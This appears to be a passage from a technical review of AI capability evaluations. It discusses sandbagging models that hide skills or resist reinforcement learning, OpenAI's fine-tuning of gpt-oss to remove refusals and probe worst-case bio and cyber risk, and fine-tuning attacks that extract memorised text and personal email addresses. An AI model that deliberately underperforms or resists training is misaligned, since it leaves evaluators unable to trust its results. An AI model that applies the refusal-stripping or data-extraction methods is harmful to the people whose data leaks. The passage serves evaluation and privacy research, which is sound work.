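Hidden capabilities are harder to elicit from some newer test models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) includes a model whose answers and internal activations both change when the password is missing. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes models that resist reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still doing well on unrelated ones. If such a model doesn't improve with training, evaluators can't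 conclude that it lacks the skill.

*Exploration Hacking* also reports that adding noise to the weights can expose these models. Taylor and colleagues had less success with noise, which raised scores by an average of 9% on tasks where their models were sandbagging and 4% on tasks where they weren't. The difference was too inconsistent to rely on.

### The worst case for a released model

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't stop people from training it further, so tests of the published version alone reveal little about the most harmful use. For this reason, before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger version of the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing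 budget in the millions of dollars, though not enough to build a comparable model from scratch.

They first used reinforcement learning to stop the model from refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and general performance stayed about the same. They then trained it separately for each subject.

Results differed greatly between the two subjects. On one set of biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fully trained model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains in biology partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability. But the model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

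In cybersecurity, the original model had never refused, so removing refusals couldn't help. Training on 264 security puzzles raised the score on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, which required chaining many steps together, every version scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues also trained the model on successful solutions and tried two ways of choosing the best of several attempts, but none of these methods added more than four points. Most failures came from general problems, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which more practice with security puzzles did little to fix.

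The trained model usually scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged under its "High" risk threshold. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach that threshold in either subject.

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they hadn't added back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They also compared gpt-oss with other open models that had not received the same extra training. The comparison underestimates what those models could do, and so may exaggerate how much risk gpt-oss adds.

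### Willingness, skill and the limits of a score

Evaluators need at least three scores to separate willingness from skill. In an invented example, the released model scores 5%, a version trained only to stop refusing scores 40%, and a version with further training in the subject scores 46%. Willingness to answer accounts for 35 points of the 41-point gain, and the further training accounts for 6. Reporting only the first and last scores could give the impression that an attacker had taught the model most of what it knew.

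Removing refusals doesn't necessarily reveal everything a model can do. When Taylor and colleagues trained their models to comply with harmful requests, refusals almost disappeared, but performance on most tasks got worse. The sandbagging models had been giving bad answers rather than refusing, and they kept giving bad answers after this training.

A model can also comply with a request without having the skill to answer it correctly. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, a wrong answer can earn a high harmfulness score because it is specific and convincing.

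The score after training is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve with the same resources, apart from sampling error. It isn't a lower bound on what the model could do before training, because some of the gain may come from newly learned capability. On the hacking challenges, for example, the password raised Oak's score by 13 points, while training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. An evaluator who attributed the whole gain from training to sandbagging would have overestimated the sandbagging almost threefold.

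Evaluators need evidence that a stronger attack wouldn't do much better before they treat the score as an estimate of the most an attacker could achieve. It helps if the score has stopped rising with more data and training, and if different methods reach similar results. The cybersecurity tests on gpt-oss offer some such evidence, but all the methods used the same simple tools and much of the same data.

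Evaluators can also try their method on a password-locked version of the model, which has a hidden ability they know about. If the method can't recover that ability, its failure to find one elsewhere is weak evidence that none exists. Evaluators have more reason to trust the method if it does recover the ability, but only for abilities hidden in a similar way.

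## How much memorised data does fine-tuning expose?

Many extraction tests use models that nobody has tried to make forget anything. The weights still hold some pretraining text word for word, but later training has made it hard to elicit, usually as a side effect. Chat training teaches a model to answer a user instead of continuing whatever text it receives, and further training on other material can weaken what the model learned earlier. The treated model may therefore be an ordinary commercial chatbot, in which case the original model is the version before chat training.

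Nothing had been deleted from this chatbot, so recovering memorised data by fine-tuning means that tests with ordinary prompts underestimate how much it has memorised. In an unlearning test, the same result would mean that a deletion had failed.

Testers count only text that the model learned before the attack, not text from the attack's own training set. This makes a clean reference much less necessary for long passages, since fine-tuning on a thousand documents is very unlikely to teach a model 50 consecutive tokens of a different document. Short items such as email addresses still need a clean reference, because a model might guess them.

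### ChatGPT before and after fine-tuning

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* describes two ways chat training hinders extraction. The chat format puts the user's text inside a conversation, so the user can't simply start a passage and let the model continue it. The model may also decline to complete text from its training data.

Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, tested the versions of ChatGPT available in late 2023 and early 2024. They prompted GPT-3.5 with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and collected 50 million tokens of output. Because OpenAI hasn't published the model's training data, the researchers searched for matches in 9 terabytes of public web text. Only 0.02% of the output tokens were part of a 50-token sequence that appeared word for word in that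 text. For GPT-3.5 Instruct, a related model without the chat training, the figure was 0.85%.

The chat model might have memorised less, or its training might have kept memorised text out of its answers. To find out which, Nasr and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach the model to continue text again. Each training example gave it the first four to six tokens of a text as the prompt and the whole text as the desired response. One training set contained 1,000 documents from The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. The other contained 1,000 memorised passages they had already extracted from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a single word endlessly. OpenAI has since patched that weakness.

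They then generated 1,000 outputs from each model. The first figure in each cell is the share of output tokens that belonged to a match, and the second is the share of outputs with at least one match.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training on Pile documents | After training on memorised passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% / 0.29% | 4.27% / 10.23% | 16.87% / 23.73% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% / 0.97% | 4.8% / 11.49% | 11.35% / 20.46% |
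| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0% / 0% | 0.12% / 0.4% | 1.44% / 3.71% |

Fine-tuning cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. The memorised passages used for fine-tuning came from an earlier attack that cost about $200. An attacker could instead download The Pile for free, and fine-tuning on its text still raised the share of GPT-3.5's outputs with a match from under 1% to 10%.

A rate of 23.73% means that nearly a quarter of the model's outputs contained some memorised text. These percentages don't measure how much of its training data the model has memorised, how much of that data an attacker could recover, or how likely a particular document is to leak.

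The size of the increase also depends on the starting rate, which is very small and hard to measure. Nasr and colleagues describe the increase for GPT-3.5 as 210-fold in one place and over 900-fold in another, apparently because they measured a starting rate of 0.08% in one sample and 0.02% in a larger one. The percentages are easier to interpret than these multiples.

### Did the matches come from the attack?

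Nasr and colleagues searched the outputs for passages from the attack's training set and found almost none. After training on the memorised passages, GPT-3.5 produced no 50-token sequence from that set. GPT-4 produced 94 out of 195,382, or 0.048%, and these were lists of two-letter combinations in alphabetical order.

A model can continue a list like "pg ph pi pj" correctly without having memorised it, and the continuation will match a web page if anyone has published the same list. Nasr and colleagues also found date sequences and alphabetical lists of countries among the text they extracted with the repeated-word prompt. A 50-token minimum doesn't exclude such cases, so a few of the matches may not be memorised text.

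The search also misses some memorised text, because the web collection doesn't contain all of OpenAI's training data. In a separate check of 494 outputs, manual web searches found about twice as many memorised examples as the automatic search. Because of these gaps and the exact matching rule, Nasr and colleagues call their results a lower bound. That is reasonable as long as predictable lists are a small part of the total.

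After training on the memorised passages, GPT-3.5 produced far more matches than GPT-3.5 Instruct, which scored 2.48% in the same test. So the attack probably did more than undo chat training. It may also have taught the model to write the kinds of text that models tend to memorise, such as licences and legal notices. That would raise the extraction rate without making any one document easier to extract.

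To test particular documents, Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned the models on longer prompts, then gave them the beginning of a document and checked whether the next 50 tokens matched exactly. They first used passages already extracted from ChatGPT but left out of the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 completed over 75% of these, so the attack can usually recover text that is known to be memorised. On excerpts from published books, it succeeded about 4% of the time. Some of those books may not have been in the training data, so the 4% doesn't measure the share of training books that the model had memorised.

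### How much of the original memorisation returns?

OpenAI hasn't released the original models behind ChatGPT, but Meta has released Llama 2 both with and without chat training. Before chat training, 9.64% of the 70-billion-parameter model's outputs contained a match. After chat training, none of 1,000 outputs did. Fine-tuning the chat model on memorised passages raised the rate to 3.71%, or 38% of the original rate.

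That result could mean that chat training erased some of the memorised text, or that the attack was too weak to bring the rest back. Nasr and colleagues think it plausible that stronger attacks could recover more. Their attack was also at a disadvantage on Llama, because the memorised passages used for fine-tuning came from ChatGPT, and Llama hadn't necessarily memorised the same ones.

Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) tried a stronger attack in *Retracing the Past*. They had noticed that just before Llama 2 strayed from a repetitive task and began to recite training data, it had usually been very uncertain about the next token for several tokens in a row. They therefore searched for prompts that would cause this uncertainty. They first fine-tuned chat models on questions paired with wrong answers, to weaken their chat training and confuse them further.

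They generated 500 outputs with each method and searched public training datasets for matches, discarding very repetitive text. They counted exact 50-token matches, as well as passages of that length with up to 5 or up to 10 wrong tokens. The table compares their method with the earlier fine-tuning attack on Pile documents.

| Model | Attack | Exact | Up to 5 wrong | Up to 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
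| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Earlier fine-tuning | 1.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| | Combined method | 3.0% | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 70B | Earlier fine-tuning | 1.0% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| | Combined method | 6.0% | 17.2% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1-Instruct 8B | Earlier fine-tuning | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| | Combined method | 2.8% | 10.2% | 10.6% |

Ko and colleagues summarise the earlier attack's exact rates as about 1% to 1.4%, but their table gives 0.2% for the smallest model. Their method reached 2.8% to 6.0%. In their introduction they emphasise 18.8% and 10.6%, but these figures allow ten wrong tokens, so they aren't comparable with exact rates from other studies.

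Allowing five wrong tokens nearly triples the rate for Llama 3-Instruct, from 6.0% to 17.2%, and allowing five more adds little, so many of its outputs must have been close copies. On Llama 2-Chat, the rate rises more evenly. Whether a close copy should count depends on the kind of leak. A news article with five changed words is still recognisable, but a phone number with one wrong digit is useless. Looser matches, like shorter ones, need a negative control.

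These percentages are based on small counts. On Llama 2-Chat, 3.0% is 15 outputs and 1.4% is 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence of a difference is much stronger for the other two models, with 30 outputs against 5 and 14 against 1.

For the same reason, it's hard to tell which part of the combined method exposed the data. On Llama 2-Chat, random prompts gave an exact rate of 1.2% without fine-tuning and 2.4% after fine-tuning on wrong answers. Using optimised prompts on the fine-tuned model raised the rate only to 3.0%, or three more outputs. When up to five wrong tokens were allowed, the optimised prompts made no difference, so the fine-tuning may matter more than the prompts.

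Even this stronger attack recovered much less from the chat model than from the original. The optimised prompts alone produced exact matches in 22.2% of outputs from Llama 2 70B before chat training and 3.0% of outputs from the fine-tuned chat version. Ko and colleagues used the prompts without the usual chat format, which many commercial services don't let their customers do.

### Personal data and easy guesses

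These attacks don't let the attacker choose which memorised text the model outputs, so they are an inefficient way to find personal data. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 produced only four phone numbers or email addresses across three outputs. An attacker who wants a particular person's address can instead train the model to supply one when given a name.

In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-2, an older open model. They trained it on each of three collections of personal data, one of which was about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron that a US regulator had made public. They then trained it on Wikipedia articles until it could no longer supply the personal details. Finally, they trained it on 30 real pairs, such as names and email addresses, and tested whether it could supply the others.

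| Data | Detail to recover | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Enron addresses | Email address | 0.11% | 35.19% |
| Addresses outside enron.com | Email address | 0.19% | 3.71% |
| European Court of Human Rights judgments | Place | 0.22% | 6.16% |
| Ai4Privacy, a collection of texts with personal details | Social security number | 0.06% | 2.08% |

The results are for the largest GPT-2 model. The first figure is misleading because many Enron employees had addresses of the form first.last@enron.com, and a model that learns this pattern from 30 examples can work out many of the others from the names. Chen and colleagues warn that this may inflate their result, so they excluded enron.com addresses from the second test. If the two tests are comparable, the attack recovered about half of the enron.com addresses but under 4% of the rest.

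The court data is also easy to guess, because a person's name often suggests a country. The social security numbers are better evidence of memorisation. The attack recovered about 33 of them, far more than guessing nine-digit numbers would produce, although repeated numbers in the data could account for some.

Another of their experiments shows that the training examples strongly affect the model's output. When all the examples used yahoo.com, so did nearly 90% of the addresses the model then produced, although most of the addresses it had originally learned were from Enron. Some of these yahoo.com addresses will be right even if the model has memorised nothing about the person, because the attacker's examples supplied the domain.

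This makes their most striking result hard to interpret. Earlier research had suggested that GPT-3.5 was trained on the Enron emails. After they fine-tuned it on ten names and email addresses, it gave the right address for 69.9% of 1,000 other people. Jailbreak prompts had recovered no correct addresses and mostly produced ones at other domains.

If 70% of a company's employees had addresses in the same format, a model trained on none of those addresses would score zero at first, because it would not have learned the company's domain. Fine-tuning on ten examples would teach it the domain and the format, and it would then score 70% on the other employees. Both scores would be almost the same as GPT-3.5's, even though the model had memorised none of the addresses it was tested on. GPT-3.5 may well have memorised many of the addresses in its own test, but the experiment can't show how many.

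The same attack on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 recovered no Enron addresses, even with 100 training examples. Meta had removed data from some sites with a lot of personal information, and Chen and colleagues think this probably excluded the Enron emails. Even without those emails in its pretraining data, a model that had learned the usual Enron address format from 100 examples should have guessed at least a few addresses correctly. The score of zero suggests that fine-tuning never taught Llama 2 the format, so it isn't a useful baseline for how many addresses GPT-3.5 could have guessed.

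A better control was available in the GPT-2 experiments. Chen and colleagues had trained the model on only half of each collection, so they could have asked the attacked model for the addresses of people who appeared only in the other half. Any correct answer would have been a guess.

### The same weight change in two models

*Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a control of this kind. The attacker, who has no real private records, has the treated model generate several possible email addresses for each name on a list, and keeps the 50 answers to which the model gives the highest average probability per token. Training a LoRA adapter on these answers makes the model better at supplying addresses in general.

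The models first learned 3,000 names and addresses from the Enron emails. They then trained on Wikipedia text, which made many of those names and addresses harder to elicit. The test covered 100 of the addresses. The table also shows the results when the attacker trained the models on 50 randomly chosen generated answers, or on 50 real names and addresses from outside the test.

| Model | Before attack | Random generated answers | Most probable answers | Real pairs |
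|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 23% | 39.0% | 40.3% | 46.3% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 42% | 53.0% | 63.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 55% | 60.0% | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| OPT-1.3B | 21% | 23.3% | 30.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52% | 57.3% | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40% | 50.3% | 53.3% | no matched run |

The attack added between 6 and 21 percentage points. Random answers also helped every model, so choosing the most probable answers accounts for only part of the gain. Real pairs worked even better, by a small margin on GPT-2 Medium and Large and a very large margin on OPT.

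These addresses are even easier to guess than those in the earlier study. Li and colleagues made the names by splitting the part of each address before the @ sign, so alice.smith@enron.com became "Alice Smith". A model given the name already has most of the address and only has to guess the punctuation and the domain. The scoring is also generous. A model can list several addresses, and its answer counts if the right one appears anywhere in up to 48 tokens of output.

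To measure the effect of guessing, Li and colleagues trained a second GPT-2 Medium in the same way, but without the 100 test addresses. It still got 13% of them right, which is a rough measure of how many a model can guess from knowing the other addresses and their formats. They then added the adapters from the attack on the first model to the second model, with no further training.

| Model | Before adding the adapters | After |
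|---|---|---|
| Had seen the 100 addresses | 42% | 63% |
| Had never seen them | 13% | 13% |

Let W₁ be the weights of the first model, W₀ those of the second, Δ the change made by an adapter, and R the share of addresses recovered. A before-and-after comparison uses only the first model:

R(W₁ + Δ) − R(W₁) = 63 − 42 = 21 points

Some of those 21 points could come from knowledge in Δ itself, such as a common address format that the attack taught the model. If so, adding Δ to the second model should raise its score as well. The control measures this:

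R(W₀ + Δ) − R(W₀) = 13 − 13 = 0 points

The weight change is the same in both cases, so the results can't differ because of what the attack taught. The main remaining difference is whether the model had seen the 100 addresses, so the control is much stronger evidence of memory than the rise from 42% to 63% alone.

However, the control doesn't run the same attack on the second model. No adapter was trained on that model or on answers it generated, and an adapter fitted to one set of weights may have little effect on another. The second model scored exactly 13% in all six runs, three using adapters trained on the most probable answers and three using adapters trained on random ones. The same 13 addresses may have been easy to guess each time, or the adapters may have barely changed the model's answers about these people.

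Li and colleagues could check this by testing the second model on other addresses that it had learned and then lost. If the adapters recovered those but not the 100 it was never trained on, that would rule out a failure to transfer. Repeating the whole attack on the second model would also help. The published control covers only GPT-2 Medium, the model where the attack worked best.

### Did the attack need the right names or answers?

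In the main test, the attacker knew the names of the people whose addresses it wanted. The model sometimes generated the right address for one of them, so the attack could end up training on correct answers, although these came from the model and not from an outside source.

Li and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with new names that were not in the original data. None of the generated answers matched an address in the test. Recovery still rose from 42% to 57.3% on GPT-2 Medium and from 55% to 69% on GPT-2 Large, so the attack doesn't depend on training on the missing addresses.

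Mixing up the names and answers in the training data made no difference either, and recovery again reached 63%. Replacing the names with one generic question left recovery at 41%. The attack seems to need examples in which the model answers a question about a named person, but the answers don't have to be correct. This is consistent with the ideas that some training affects access to many facts at once and that gradient alignment is why other examples can help.

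In another experiment, Li and colleagues took the names from a separate field in the emails instead of creating them from the addresses. Fine-tuning raised recovery on GPT-2 Large from 29% to 84%. The initial 29% counted only the model's greedy answer to each question, but the attacker also sampled five others, and each set of generated answers already contained 49 to 51 exact target addresses before any fine-tuning. Much of the data was therefore less hidden than the initial score suggested, although the attacker could not tell which answers were right.

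### When the addresses don't come back

Li and colleagues also tested addresses that a model can't work out from the name. They gave invented people email addresses made of 12 random characters at a made-up domain. GPT-2 Medium learned 95% of the pairs in the test, and training it on Wikipedia text then reduced this to 1%. An earlier version of the attack, with three rounds of training, raised this to only 2%, and the one-round version left it at 1%.

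For random strings, ordinary further training either removed the information or hid it too well for this attack to recover. The attack is particularly weak here because a model that can't produce any of the random strings can't generate useful examples of them. Training on real pairs would be a fairer test of whether any information remained.

This result also limits what we can conclude from the Enron addresses. The models may have remembered only a little about each one, such as its domain, and filled in the rest from the name. The control would still detect this as an effect of having seen the address, but recovering an address this way doesn't show that the model had stored all of it.

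A test on 714 addresses outside enron.com supports this caution. The three-round attack raised recovery only from 46% to 46.7%, while training on real pairs raised it to 80.7%. So the addresses that the three-round attack failed to recover weren't necessarily gone. But some of the increase to 80.7% may come from better guessing, since the real pairs could have taught the model about common domains and formats.

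The attack also recovered almost nothing after deliberate unlearning with NPO. After mild unlearning, GPT-2 Medium retained 71% of the addresses, and the attack raised this to 71.3%. After stronger unlearning, the model retained 32%, and the attack did not change this in any of the three runs.

Li and colleagues suggest that particular information may be harder to recover after direct suppression than after ordinary further training. They don't claim that NPO is robust in general, and other experiments give good reason not to. Hu and colleagues, for example, trained on related public text and restored much of what NPO had seemed to remove. The unchanged 32% could mean that NPO really removed the addresses, or that the examples generated by the treated model were too weak to undo the treatment. Li and colleagues tested only generated answers on the NPO models, so distinguishing these explanations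 would require an attack with real pairs, repeated on a model that had never seen the addresses.
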